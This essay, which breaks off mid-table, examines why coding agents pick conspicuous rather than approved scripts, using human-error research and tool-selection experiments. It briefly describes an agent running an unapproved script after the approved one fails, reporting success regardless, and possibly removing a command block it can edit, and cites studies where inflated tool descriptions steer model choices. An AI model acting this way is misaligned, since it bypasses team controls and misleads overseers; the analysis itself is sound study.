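# Why coding agents pick the most salient tool rather than the sanctioned one

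## Several scripts for one job: what the agent sees and what counts as approved

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. They work in repositories, the folders that hold a project's code, documentation and history. An old repository tends to have several scripts for nearly the same job. For example, someone writes a deployment script, someone else replaces it two years later, and nobody deletes the original. The team knows which script to run, but a coding agent starts without that knowledge and sometimes runs one of the others.

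An agent might choose the wrong script because it has a more conspicuous name, is newer, or looks like a closer match to the request. The model may also have picked up a habit in training, or the rule that would have settled the matter may be missing or out of date. The repair depends on the cause, since renaming a file doesn't supply a missing rule.

An invented repository makes the problem concrete.

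```
Makefile                 "make deploy" calls deploy.sh
deploy.sh                old
docs/RELEASING.md        names scripts/release.py
scripts/release.py       approved
tools/quick_deploy.sh    new, for staging
```

The team deploys new versions to production with `scripts/release.py`, but only `docs/RELEASING.md` identifies it as the production script. The team previously used `deploy.sh`, which the Makefile shortcut `make deploy` still runs. The newest script, `tools/quick_deploy.sh`, deploys to staging, a copy of the system where developers try changes before customers get them. No instruction file (such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, whose text an agent receives automatically) mentions deployment. A developer starts an agent in the root folder and types "deploy the new version", meaning production.

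### From the request to the command

The model has no direct access to any of these files. A harness, the software around the model, supplies its context (the text it works from), runs its commands and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness assembles a prompt, and the model outputs either a message to the user or a request to call a tool, such as running `ls`. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The turn ends when the model outputs a message to the user. The model's only information about this repository is what it absorbed in training and what has passed through this loop.

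The first prompt is already long before the developer's four-word request is added. In Codex, according to Bolin, it opens with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and general instructions for the model. It then describes the sandbox (the limits on file and network access) and gives the text of any instruction files, the working directory and the type of shell, followed by the request. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows that Claude Code also starts with a system prompt, and Anthropic lists the working directory, the git branch and status, and the recent commits among the things that load at startup. Neither sequence includes a listing of the repository's files, so the scripts are probably not in the context yet. The recent commits may be an exception. If the latest one reads "Add quick_deploy.sh", the newest script's name is in the context before the agent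 has looked for anything.

Suppose the agent now lists the root folder. The output has five entries: `Makefile`, `deploy.sh`, `docs`, `scripts` and `tools`. Of the three scripts, only the old one, `deploy.sh`, is visible.

A more careful agent also searches. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes two search tools in Claude Code, one for finding files by name and one for finding text inside them. A name search for "deploy" returns `deploy.sh` and `tools/quick_deploy.sh` but misses `scripts/release.py` and `docs/RELEASING.md`, whose names don't contain the word. The tool sorts results by modification time (Anthropic does not specify the direction) and stops at 100 files. Git does not store modification times, so the order is almost useless for judging a script's age in a fresh clone, though it can help a good deal on a developer's own machine. A text search for "deploy" also finds `docs/RELEASING.md`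 if the document uses the word. But by default this tool returns only file paths, not the matching lines, so the agent sees `docs/RELEASING.md` as one path among several and has to open it to learn what it says.

The agent may well open `deploy.sh` first. The script builds the project and copies it to a server, which looks right. The agent may then open the Makefile and find that `make deploy` calls the same script. This looks like confirmation, but both files reflect the same superseded decision. The agent runs `./deploy.sh`, the command exits without an error, and the agent reports that the new version is live. If it had opened one more file, it would have had the information to run `scripts/release.py` instead. Some agents would open that file.

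### Declared tools and discovered scripts

Most experiments on how models choose tools use declared tools rather than scripts. The harness presents a declared tool to the model with a name, a description and a list of parameters. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) points out that the common protocols for connecting tools show the model only these components, so the model chooses among declared tools based on their text.

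The deployment scripts are discovered scripts rather than declared tools. The agent finds them by listing, searching or reading the repository, often with only a file name to go by. Codex declares a shell tool, which takes the command as a parameter and whose description in Bolin's example begins "Runs a shell command and returns its output". In the harness, running `deploy.sh` and running `scripts/release.py` are calls to this same tool with different command strings, and the tool's declaration has no field for marking one of those strings as approved.

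A discovered script therefore comes with less evidence than a declared tool. The agent can get more by opening the file and reading every line, but this may not help much. From the code of `scripts/release.py`, the agent can learn how the script deploys, but not necessarily that the team chose it over `deploy.sh`. If both scripts work, they look equally legitimate in their code.

The two kinds overlap somewhat. Claude Code at first lists tools from MCP servers by name only, and fetches their full definitions when a task calls for them. (The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting outside tools to models.) Until then, the agent has about as little information as a file name provides. A team can also make `scripts/release.py` more visible by wrapping it in a skill, a packaged procedure with a short description. Anthropic explains that these descriptions load before the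 user types anything.

An agent that sees only file names and locations has to infer each file's purpose from them. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* treats this as normal and useful: a file called `test_utils.py` in a `tests` folder implies a different purpose from a file of the same name among the core logic, and timestamps can indicate relevance. The guide also warns against overlapping tools, on the grounds that if a human engineer can't tell which tool fits, an agent can't do better. This is engineering advice, not a measurement, and it doesn't specify which engineer. In the example, anyone on the team could name the right script at once, but the agent is in the position of a contractor on their first morning, who could not.

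### Salience, recency and apparent task fit

Salience is how much a tool's name, location or wording makes an agent likely to pick it, regardless of whether it is the right tool. Apparent task fit is how well a tool's name or description matches the wording of the request. This match can also mislead, because the person who typed "deploy" may not know or care what the team called its script.

A script can be recent in three ways, which are easy to confuse. The agent may have seen or used it recently in the session, someone may have changed the file recently, or the file may be labeled with a recent date or a high version number. Anyone can add such a label, and it doesn't have to be kept up to date.

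| Cue | Where it points in the example |
|---|---|
| Salience | `deploy.sh`: root folder, short plain name |
| Recently seen or used in the session | Whichever script the agent last handled; `tools/quick_deploy.sh` if it deployed to staging an hour ago |
| Recently changed on disk | `tools/quick_deploy.sh` |
| Marked with a recent date or version | None of them; a `deploy_v2.sh` would qualify |
| Apparent task fit | `deploy.sh` and `make deploy`, which repeat the verb |
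| Approval for production | `scripts/release.py` |

Only the approval itself reliably identifies the approved script. The table also shows why a single bad run reveals little about its cause. An agent that ran `deploy.sh` may have done so because the file sat in the root, because its name repeated the verb in the request, or because a model trained on a lot of public code has probably seen many root-level files called `deploy.sh`. The last possibility is a default preference, meaning what a model chooses when the repository gives no guidance. Separating these causes requires changing one at a time. Moving `deploy.sh` into a subfolder makes it less prominent without changing its name. Asking the agent to "release the new version" shifts the verbal match to `scripts/release.py` without moving any files.

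The harness can also reload recently modified files into the agent's context. When a long session fills the context, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, then re-reads up to five files the agent has handled, choosing the most recently modified. If the agent had read many files, including the new `tools/quick_deploy.sh` and the older `docs/RELEASING.md`, its context could then contain the script itself but only a summary of the release document.

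### Where the approval is recorded

A sanctioned tool is one that the people responsible for the repository have approved for a given job. The team has sanctioned `tools/quick_deploy.sh` for staging, so the same command can be wrong for another job. People decide what is approved, and a file can only record their decision. Some records reach the model automatically, some only if it looks for them, and some never.

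The instruction file has the best chance of getting the agent to use the approved script. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories that have one. It also found that agents follow the instructions in these files well, although the files did not generally raise the share of tasks the agents solved. The tasks were bug fixes and new features, so the finding applies to deployment only by analogy. Still, one line naming `scripts/release.py` would probably have changed the outcome in the example.

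The line helps only if the agent loads the file that contains it. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex walks from the project root down to the directory where the user started it, takes at most one file per directory, ignores file names that are not on its list and, by default, stops adding files at 32 KiB. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only when the working directory and the directories above it contain no CLAUDE.md. A private CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a developer who keeps personal notes in that file can stop the team's AGENTS.md from loading, but only on their own machine.

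An agent may never see a rule placed next to the script it protects. Suppose the instruction to deploy only through `release.py` is in a CLAUDE.md in the `scripts` folder. Claude Code loads that file only once the agent reads or edits something in `scripts`, so an agent that finds `deploy.sh` in the root and runs it without opening that folder never sees the rule. If Codex is started in the root, it stops searching for instruction files there and does not load an AGENTS.md in `scripts` at all.

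Other documentation, such as `docs/RELEASING.md`, reaches the model only if the agent opens it or something pulls it in. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that a path with an @ sign in front of it is an import, and Claude Code loads the whole file at launch. The same path in backticks is a mention, which the agent has to decide to follow. Some teams prefer mentions. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI abandoned a single large AGENTS.md, partly because it filled with stale rules that agents could not tell from current ones. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a map to a `docs` folder. This keeps the context small, but the agent must then open another file to learn which script is approved.

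Build configuration looks like an official record and often is one. In the example it records a decision that the team has since reversed, and nobody has updated it. Instruction files age as well. *Agent READMEs* (2025), *Agent READMEs* (2025)

A study of how instruction files change over time examined 100 commits that edited an existing file. Of these, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any, so an old line recommending `deploy.sh` would have a good chance of surviving.

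Permissions work differently because they act on the command, not on the model's judgement. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, separates enforceable command rules from natural-language instructions, and Claude Code makes the same distinction. A rule that blocks `deploy.sh` takes effect whether or not the rule is in the model's context. But it only prohibits that script, so the agent still has to find out which one is approved, and `tools/quick_deploy.sh` is still available.

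Teams also know things they never wrote down. Lopopolo writes that, for the agent, anything it cannot reach in its context while running does not exist, including what is in chat threads and people's heads. Claude Code's auto memory, the notes the agent keeps between sessions, can capture a little of this knowledge. If a developer corrects the agent once, the correction may still apply the next day. But the notes stay on that machine, so a colleague's agent can make the same error.

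### Three ways to the wrong script

An agent can run `deploy.sh` because it never saw that `scripts/release.py` was the approved script. It may have listed the root directory, found a plausible script and stopped looking, or the instruction file that named `scripts/release.py` may not have loaded.

The agent can also see the approval and misinterpret it. For example, it might read in `docs/RELEASING.md` that releases go through `scripts/release.py`. If it takes "release" to mean packaging a version and "deploy" to mean putting that package on a server, it may conclude that it needs a different script to deploy. This team doesn't separate the two that way, though many others do. Contradictory records can cause the same problem. Anthropic warns that when two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

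The agent may also see which script is approved, understand the rule and use another script anyway. For example, it tries `scripts/release.py`, which stops because a credential is missing, and then runs `deploy.sh` because that one works. Research on human error draws similar distinctions between slips, mistakes and violations. Placing the rule better helps an agent that never saw it, and clearer wording helps one that misread it, but neither does much about an agent that understood the rule and put finishing the task first.

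The finished work rarely reveals which of these happened. In all three cases the new version is live, the command reported success and the agent's final message is positive. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found a slightly similar pattern in ordinary programming tasks. Instruction files produced no measurable gain in correctness in three Python repositories, but one way of supplying them cut the number of wasteful full test runs, a change that the pass rates did not show. Commits are no better as a record, because running a deployment script need not change any file in the repository. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), which checks agents' commits against written instructions, has to exclude every instruction for which it cannot build an observable indicator.

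Whether an agent reports a conflict it encounters depends heavily on the product. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave agents 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one coding convention and the existing code used another. Each agent did 80 runs. Claude Code's closing message pointed out the conflict in all but one of them, while Codex CLI's did so in only two, so a team relying on Codex CLI's final replies would have missed nearly all of the conflicts. These conflicts concerned matters like logging, not the choice of a script.

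Session logs are more informative. A user can check in Codex logs which instruction files loaded, and Claude Code can record the same through a hook (a command that runs automatically at a fixed point in the session). The sequence of tool calls shows whether the agent ever opened `docs/RELEASING.md`. These records are enough to establish that an approval never entered the context. If it did enter, a user needs to see some of the model's reasoning to tell whether the agent misread the approval or deliberately departed from it. In the Codex records that Bolin prints, the reasoning appears as a short summary next to an encrypted block.

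## What research on human error says about picking the wrong tool

People also pick the wrong tool when the right one is available, and psychologists have collected and classified such errors for decades. Their cases involve people using kettles, cars and cockpit controls, so they can't show what a coding agent does, but they suggest mechanisms that experimenters can test on agents one at a time.

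Much of the vocabulary comes from the British psychologist James Reason. His book chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* classifies errors by comparing what people intended with what they did. If a doctor means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5, that is a slip, because the action departed from a correct intention. If the doctor uses the wrong formula and correctly writes down the result, that is a mistake, because the action followed a bad plan. A violation is a knowing departure from a rule. The UK's Health and Safety Executive also separates unintentional errors from intentional violations, according to *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, a study of accidents in South Korea.

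By this test, most wrong deployments in the example repository would be mistakes. An agent that takes `deploy.sh` for the production script and runs it has done what it set out to do. In a slip, the agent would write that it was about to run `scripts/release.py` and then issue `./deploy.sh`, and anyone reading the log could see the mismatch. Mistakes leave no such mismatch, and Reason writes that they can pass unnoticed for long periods and remain a matter of debate even after someone detects them, in a passage quoted in the Flight Safety Foundation's review of his book *A Life in Error*.

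Reason's chapter also describes people misapplying good rules, applying bad ones and failing to apply good ones. "The script named after the job does the job" is a good rule that fails in this repository. `make deploy` amounts to a bad rule that nobody has withdrawn. The line in `docs/RELEASING.md` is a good rule that an agent can fail to apply. Reason adds that failing to follow a standard procedure can be an error or a violation, so the omission alone doesn't show which it was.

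### How a familiar routine takes over

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection and the rest from sources such as Reason's studies and pilot-error reports. He left out errors of decision making and problem solving, so his theory of slips covers only cases where the intention was already sound.

In Norman's theory, a schema is an organized unit of memory that can direct an action. An intention such as "drive home" is the top-level schema. It activates lower-level schemas for steering, braking and following the route, which then run largely without supervision. Each schema has a level of activation and a set of trigger conditions. It takes effect when it is active enough and the situation matches its conditions well enough. Norman assumes a trade-off between the two, so a highly active schema can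 take effect even when the situation fits it poorly.

Norman describes capture errors this way: "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." His own example is a trip to the fish store. The route is almost the same as his much more familiar route home, so he represents the trip as the drive home plus a deviation at a certain point. The schema for that deviation has to be active when he gets there. If it isn't, he continues the usual drive and arrives home without any fish.

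According to this account, such errors occur only when two routines resemble each other. At the point where the routines diverge, the better-learned one replaces the other. A driver heading for the fish store can end up at home, but the theory gives no reason to expect a driver heading home to end up at the fish store.

Reason calls these errors strong habit intrusions and estimates that they make up about 40% of absent-minded slips. People usually rate the intruding activity as recent and frequent, and it shares locations, movements and objects with the intended one. A change of goal or local conditions makes the error more likely. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died. The 40% figure needs some caution. Norman declined to give percentages for his own collection of slips because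 observers are selective about what they record, and other collections probably have the same weakness.

Norman also describes slips in which the intention is right but the person's description of the object is too loose. One person puts the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup with the same size opening. Another means to measure out rice but pours cooking oil, because both are in glass containers on the counter. These description errors resemble the choice among deployment scripts more closely than the fish store example does, because "the deploy script" fits `deploy.sh` and `tools/quick_deploy.sh` about equally well.

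Norman also argues that to notice a slip, a person has to compare the action with the intention at the right level of detail. In one incident, a driver who wanted the passenger to adjust the mirror said "window" instead, and kept repeating it as the passenger grew more confused. Norman suggests that the driver was checking whether the word came out properly rather than whether it was the right word. A command's exit status is a similarly limited check, because it shows only whether the command ran without an error.

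### Similarity matching and frequency gambling

Reason's *Human Error* (1990) set out to identify the cognitive processes behind many types of error. Two of the best known are similarity matching and frequency gambling. In *Decision Making in the Real World*, a set of slides for aviators, Reason lists them alongside conscious inference as the ways the mind searches its store of knowledge.

Similarity matching retrieves whatever best fits the cues. Asked what barks, wags its tail and is man's best friend, people answer "dog". When the cues fit many answers, frequency gambling favors the ones that come up most often. Asked to name four-legged animals, people tend to start with dogs, cats and horses. In ordinary cases the two work together. In his slides, Reason asks who said that the lamps were going out all over Europe, and predicts that most of the audience will think of Winston Churchill,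 though it was Sir Edward Grey. The line fits a British statesman in wartime, and Churchill is the one most people have heard of.

Recent experience can add to the effect. Reason describes a children's game in which the answers to a series of questions are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke". The last question asks for the name of the white of an egg. Most people say "yolk", even though the question contains the correct answer, "the white". The earlier rhymes have primed them to say "yolk", which is also strongly associated with "egg".

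Reason's general explanation is under-specification. When a mental process lacks something it needs, such as attention, knowledge or clear information, it defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and appropriate to the context. He considers this sensible, since such a response has usually worked before. When it fails, people in the field call the error "strong but wrong", which the Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors* defines as behavior that fits past practice rather than present circumstances. Teaching slides from King Saud University (2012) apply the phrase to people who misread an emergency because they used diagnostic rules that had worked well in normal conditions.

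"Deploy the new version" is an under-specified request because it names neither the environment nor the script. Similarity matching and frequency gambling would both lead to `deploy.sh`. That choice is also literally "strong but wrong", because running `deploy.sh` was correct until the team replaced it.

### Luchins's water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed how quickly a habit of this kind can form. In the experiments reported in his 1942 *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, participants had to measure out a given amount of water using three jars of known capacity and an unlimited supply. The practice problems all had the same solution: fill jar B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice. Luchins then introduced critical problems that could be solved either this way or by a much shorter method.

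In one critical problem, A holds 23 units, B holds 49 and C holds 3, and the target is 20.

| Method | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced: B − A − 2C | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 | 20 |
| Short: A − C | 23 − 3 | 20 |

Luchins gave two critical problems, then one that only the short method could solve (jars of 28, 76 and 3, with a target of 25), then two more critical problems. In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two critical problems used the long method. The figure was still above 60% on the last two, even though the problem in between had required the short method. People who skip the practice problems usually see the short method at once. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, a German word for a mental set.

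Warnings helped somewhat. When Luchins told participants "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), though the rest may have gone on as before. A later text on the same experiments, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces, describes most attempts to prevent or weaken the effect as quite ineffective.

If frequency drives the habit, more practice should make it stronger. Luchins reported informally that extra practice made no difference, but Crooks and McNeil gave people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell linearly as the number rose. Their result fits Reason's account better than Luchins's impression does.

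The jar problems resemble the deployment problem in that the habitual method works. A participant who measures the right amount gets no signal that a better method exists, and neither does an agent that runs `deploy.sh` successfully. But the participant can discover the short method by looking harder at the numbers, whereas an agent can't determine by thought alone which script the team approved.

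### Look-alike drug names

Hospitals have a naming problem much like the repository's. Many drugs have names that look or sound alike, and a patient who gets the wrong one may die. In *Proposal of a Tall Man Letter list for German-speaking countries*, Heck, Groh and colleagues (2021) describe how three such mix-ups at their university hospital led them to look for countermeasures. Reliable error rates are harder to find than individual cases. The US Food and Drug Administration collects over 100,000 reports of suspected medication errors of all kinds each year, but *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* notes that published reports of wrong-drug errors are often anecdotal.

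One popular remedy is Tall Man lettering, which uses capitals to distinguish similar drug names, as in hydrOXYzine and hydrALAZINE. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* reviews the experiments, in which error rates vary a lot with the task.

| Task | Participants | Tall Man | Lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock drug packs, one similar pair among 20 | 20 | 3% | 7.8% |
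| 60 pairs of similar names, black print | 28 | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Comparing two names that differ | 56 | 11.1% | 17.2% |
| Comparing two names that are the same | 56 | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Searching for a name that is absent | 127 | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Searching for a name that is present | 127 | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 20 confusable pairs, several letter styles | 144 | 16–18% | 22% |

Tall Man capitals helped most when people compared two different names, and errors rose when the names were the same. Perhaps the capitals make people more likely to answer "different", which helps only when the names differ. When the target was present, as the right drug normally is on a pharmacy shelf, the gain was 0.2 percentage points. In the experiment with 144 people, names entirely in capitals had a 16% error rate, as low as any version of Tall Man, so some of the benefit may come from larger letters rather than from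 marking the part that differs. These were controlled tasks, so they don't measure how many patients receive the wrong drug.

A team with easily confused script names can do better by renaming the scripts than by using Tall Man lettering, which only capitalizes the letters that differ. Renaming `tools/quick_deploy.sh` to `deploy_staging.sh` makes the name more distinct and also shows what the script is for. Capitals don't add that information, and a model that receives file names as text would not get the visual cue that larger letters give a pharmacist.

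### Why forcing functions rank above warnings

A forcing function is a design feature that prevents the wrong action from going ahead. If an oral syringe doesn't fit an intravenous line, for example, a tired nurse who picks it up by mistake can't inject its contents into a vein. Safety specialists commonly rank such measures at the top, with standard procedures and checklists further down and warnings and training near the bottom. They reason that forcing functions work even when a person's attention lapses, which is when slips happen, while warnings and training work only if the person remembers them and pays attention at the critical moment.

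Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, argues that one bad condition, such as time pressure, can lead to an almost unlimited variety of unsafe acts, so preventing a particular act from recurring achieves little. He recommends removing the conditions that produce unsafe acts and, since some will happen anyway, putting defenses between the act and the damage. Reason uses the term latent failure for a decision whose harm lies dormant until something triggers it, and the `make deploy` target that still calls the old script is a small example.

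Safety data from two industries seem to differ on how often the written rule itself is at fault. Reason cites an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants, which identified 387 root causes and attributed 52% of them to human performance. Of those human performance causes, 43% were deficient procedures or documentation and 16% were failures to follow procedures.

Surgical staff reported something closer to the opposite. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting* lists 4,346 causes for 2,563 incidents. Staff attributed 16.2% of cases to someone not following a procedure, 5.6% to someone not knowing one, and 5.0% to a procedure that was missing, incomplete or unclear. The method may explain part of the contrast, because staff chose from a list of predefined causes and "not followed" can cover both ignoring a procedure and forgetting it.

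Investigators can also stop too early. *Our first review*, a study of incident investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, found that about 46% of the root causes related to staff behavior, such as violations or lapses of concentration. It calls such findings superficial because they show only that humans are imperfect. Reason's later chapter gives a more useful finding from British railway data. A small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases in which drivers passed a red light, which suggested that those signals were hard to see rather than that the drivers were careless. Similarly, if different agents pick the same wrong script across many sessions, it makes sense to suspect the repository's layout before the models.

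Forcing functions have limits too. Reason notes that operators often disable defenses to pursue goals that seem sensible at the time. The test plan at Chernobyl, for example, required operators there to switch off the emergency core cooling system. Similarly, an agent with write access to the file that contains a block could remove the block.

### Predictions for coding agents

Each mechanism implies something different about which script an agent will run, and the example repository is enough to test them.

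If the agent chooses by similarity matching, its choice should depend on how well a script's name matches the wording of the request. An experimenter can test this by giving several scripts identical contents and swapping their names between runs while keeping the request the same. The agent should keep choosing the script whose name best fits the request, whichever folder it is in. Rewording the request to include "release" should also shift choices toward `release.py`. If the agent instead keeps choosing whatever is in the root folder, location matters more than how well the name fits the request.

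Frequency gambling predicts that when several options fit equally well, agents will prefer the familiar one. A test would pair a common file name with a rare one that matches the request equally well. Reason's idea of under-specification also predicts that the preference for the common name should shrink as the request becomes more precise. If the preference persists after the developer has named the environment and the release document, missing detail in the request doesn't fully explain it.

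Familiarity can also build up within a session, and Crooks and McNeil's design can be used almost unchanged to test this. The agent first completes 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20 staging deployments with `tools/quick_deploy.sh`, then gets a request to deploy to production. Errors should rise with the number of staging deployments.

Testing for capture requires a longer task. Suppose the staging and production procedures both run the tests, raise the version number and build a package, and differ only in the upload command. In a comparison condition, the two procedures differ from the first step. If capture is the cause, the agent should make more errors when the opening steps are shared, and most of those errors should be at the upload, where it follows the procedure it has used more often. The comparison is needed because a simple preference for the familiar script would produce errors in both conditions.

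### Whether the analogy holds without lapses of attention

Norman and Reason explain slips largely as failures of attention. People perform skilled actions automatically but need to attend to the critical choice points, and they slip when their attention is elsewhere. Reason calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled. A language model may have no comparable lapses. It isn't distracted by unrelated worries while typing a command, and the harness sends it the accumulated prompt again at every step. The "attention" in a language model is a calculation that weights parts of the text, and the name is not evidence that the model has attention that can wander as a person's does.

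Several predictions from research on human error depend on traits specific to people and don't carry over to agents. There is no reason to expect an agent to make more errors because it is tired or preoccupied with something outside the task. An agent working on two tasks at once might well do worse, but its longer, more cluttered context would be a simpler explanation than preoccupation.

The similarity prediction still applies in full, because it requires only that the agent choose among candidates by how well they match a description. The frequency prediction also still applies, because it requires only that the system fill gaps with what is common, and a model trained to predict text has learned which continuations are common. Experiments on models are needed to determine how strongly that training affects the choice of tools.

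Capture applies to agents in a weaker form. When two sequences begin the same way, any system that continues sequences from past examples may drift toward the more familiar ending. But Norman explains the missed turn as an intention that has lost activation, and the request normally stays in an agent's context word for word. The exception is a long session in which the harness has replaced the conversation with a summary. If the summary omits "production", the agent is missing information, which is a different fault from capture. An experimenter can distinguish the two faults by running the same task once with the full request in context and once with a summary that omits the detail.

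Luchins's results may transfer to agents better than Norman's, because Luchins's participants weren't absent-minded. They were deliberately working out sums and still repeated the method that had just worked. The idea of a violation is harder to apply to agents, because a violation requires knowing the rule and intending to break it, and intent may not be visible in a session log. Still, when an agent names a conflict and proceeds anyway, as happened in Xu and Wu's experiment, inattention is not a plausible explanation.

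The case for ranking warnings so low is also weaker for agents. People miss warnings because they are thinking about something else, but a warning in an agent's context is part of the text from which the model produces its next command. Warnings might therefore work better on agents than on people, if they enter the context before the command runs.

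## Experiments with interchangeable tools: order, names and descriptions

An experimenter can isolate a model's preferences by offering it several tools that do the same thing. If the model steadily prefers one of them, the cause must be something other than what the tools do, such as a tool's place in the list, the wording of its description, or something the model learned in training. The candidates are nearly always declared tools. Usually no choice is wrong, unlike in experiments with canary tools, which are decoys that look suitable but can't do the job.

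### Position in the list

Faghih and colleagues ran the simplest version of this design. They took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with the one tool needed to answer it, and added an identical copy of that tool. GPT-4.1 used the first-listed copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, figures that overlap because a model can call both. It used at least one copy correctly in 81.0% of cases, so the second copy was the only one it used correctly in 0.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, used the first copy correctly in 76.7% of cases and the second in none.

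Newer models show the same effect. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini two tools with identical listings, and the first-listed tool's share of selections was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. In the most recent replication, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026. In one task, placing an order, the models chose between two tools that differed only in name, and all five picked the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials. Li and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so a model that reasons at length before choosing might be less affected by the order of the tools.

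A model's preferred position can change between experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first tool every time in that order-placing comparison, but in one of Wang's experiments it chose the second of two neutral listings in 79% of trials. The experiments differed both in their tasks and in whether the model had to call a tool, and neither shows which difference reversed the preference.

Position matters most when the model has little other basis for choosing. Li and colleagues gave five models two email tools, one of which had an extra field for copying in another recipient. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models picked the first-listed tool in 81% to 100% of trials. When the request mentioned one, all five picked the tool with the extra field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. This fits Reason's idea of under-specification, since the models defaulted to the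 first tool only when the request didn't determine which one to use.

### Measuring a preference for one tool

Testing tools in a single fixed order can't separate a model's preference for a tool from its preference for a position in the list. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) addressed this by varying the order. They assembled ten clusters of five real web services that do the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation, and wrote 100 requests per cluster that all five services could answer. They gave each model every request five times, rotating the list so that each service appeared once in every position.

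They measured bias with total variation distance, which compares a model's choices with an even split. For *K* tools with shares *P*₁ to *P*ₖ, the formula is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Suppose a model gives one of five tools 60% of its calls and each of the others 10%. An even split would give each tool 20%.

| Tool | Share of calls | Even share | Difference |
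|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The differences add up to 0.8, and half of that is 0.4, so 40% of the calls would have to go to a different tool to even out the shares. The measure is 0 for an even split and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same one of five tools.

Blankenstein and colleagues calculated this score once for the tools and once for the positions in the list. Rotating the list separates a preference for a tool from a preference for a position, because each tool comes first equally often. A model that always picked the first tool would score 0.8 for position and 0 for tools, and a model that always picked tool A would score the reverse. All seven models fell between these extremes.

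| Model | Bias toward particular tools | Bias toward positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

Position mattered mainly in clusters where no tool clearly dominated, a pattern these averages hide. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 also tended to favor the same tools. Models from five developers would be unlikely to agree by chance, so something in the tools' text or in the models' shared training material probably explains the agreement.

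Blankenstein and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, picks out the tools that can do the job and a program then chooses one of them at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108 and the position bias from 0.422 to 0.079. The filter rarely let through an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones.

The method suits a marketplace, where the aim is to treat equivalent vendors fairly. It would work badly in the example repository, where both `deploy.sh` and `scripts/release.py` can deploy to production. A filter that checks only capability would keep both, and the random draw would pick the old script half the time. Filtering out unapproved tools is a different remedy.

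### Assertive wording and claims of maintenance

In their main experiments, Faghih and colleagues gave models two copies of the same tool and edited only one copy's description. They ran each request with the copies in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. The strongest single edit added a sentence calling the tool the most effective one for the purpose and saying that it "should be called whenever possible". With this edit, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited copy more than seven times as often as the original.

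Another edit added "This function is actively maintained." GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 79.7% of cases and the original in 18.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 47.7% and 27.1%. Nothing about the tool's maintenance had changed, and the models had no way to check the claim.

Faghih and colleagues then extended the test to ten models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, BitAgent-8B, Hammer2.1-7B, ToolACE-2-8B, watt-tool-8B and xLAM-2-8B-FC-R. Results for four of them on a larger set of requests show how much models differ. Each cell gives correct use of the edited copy, then of the original.

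| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | ToolACE-2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
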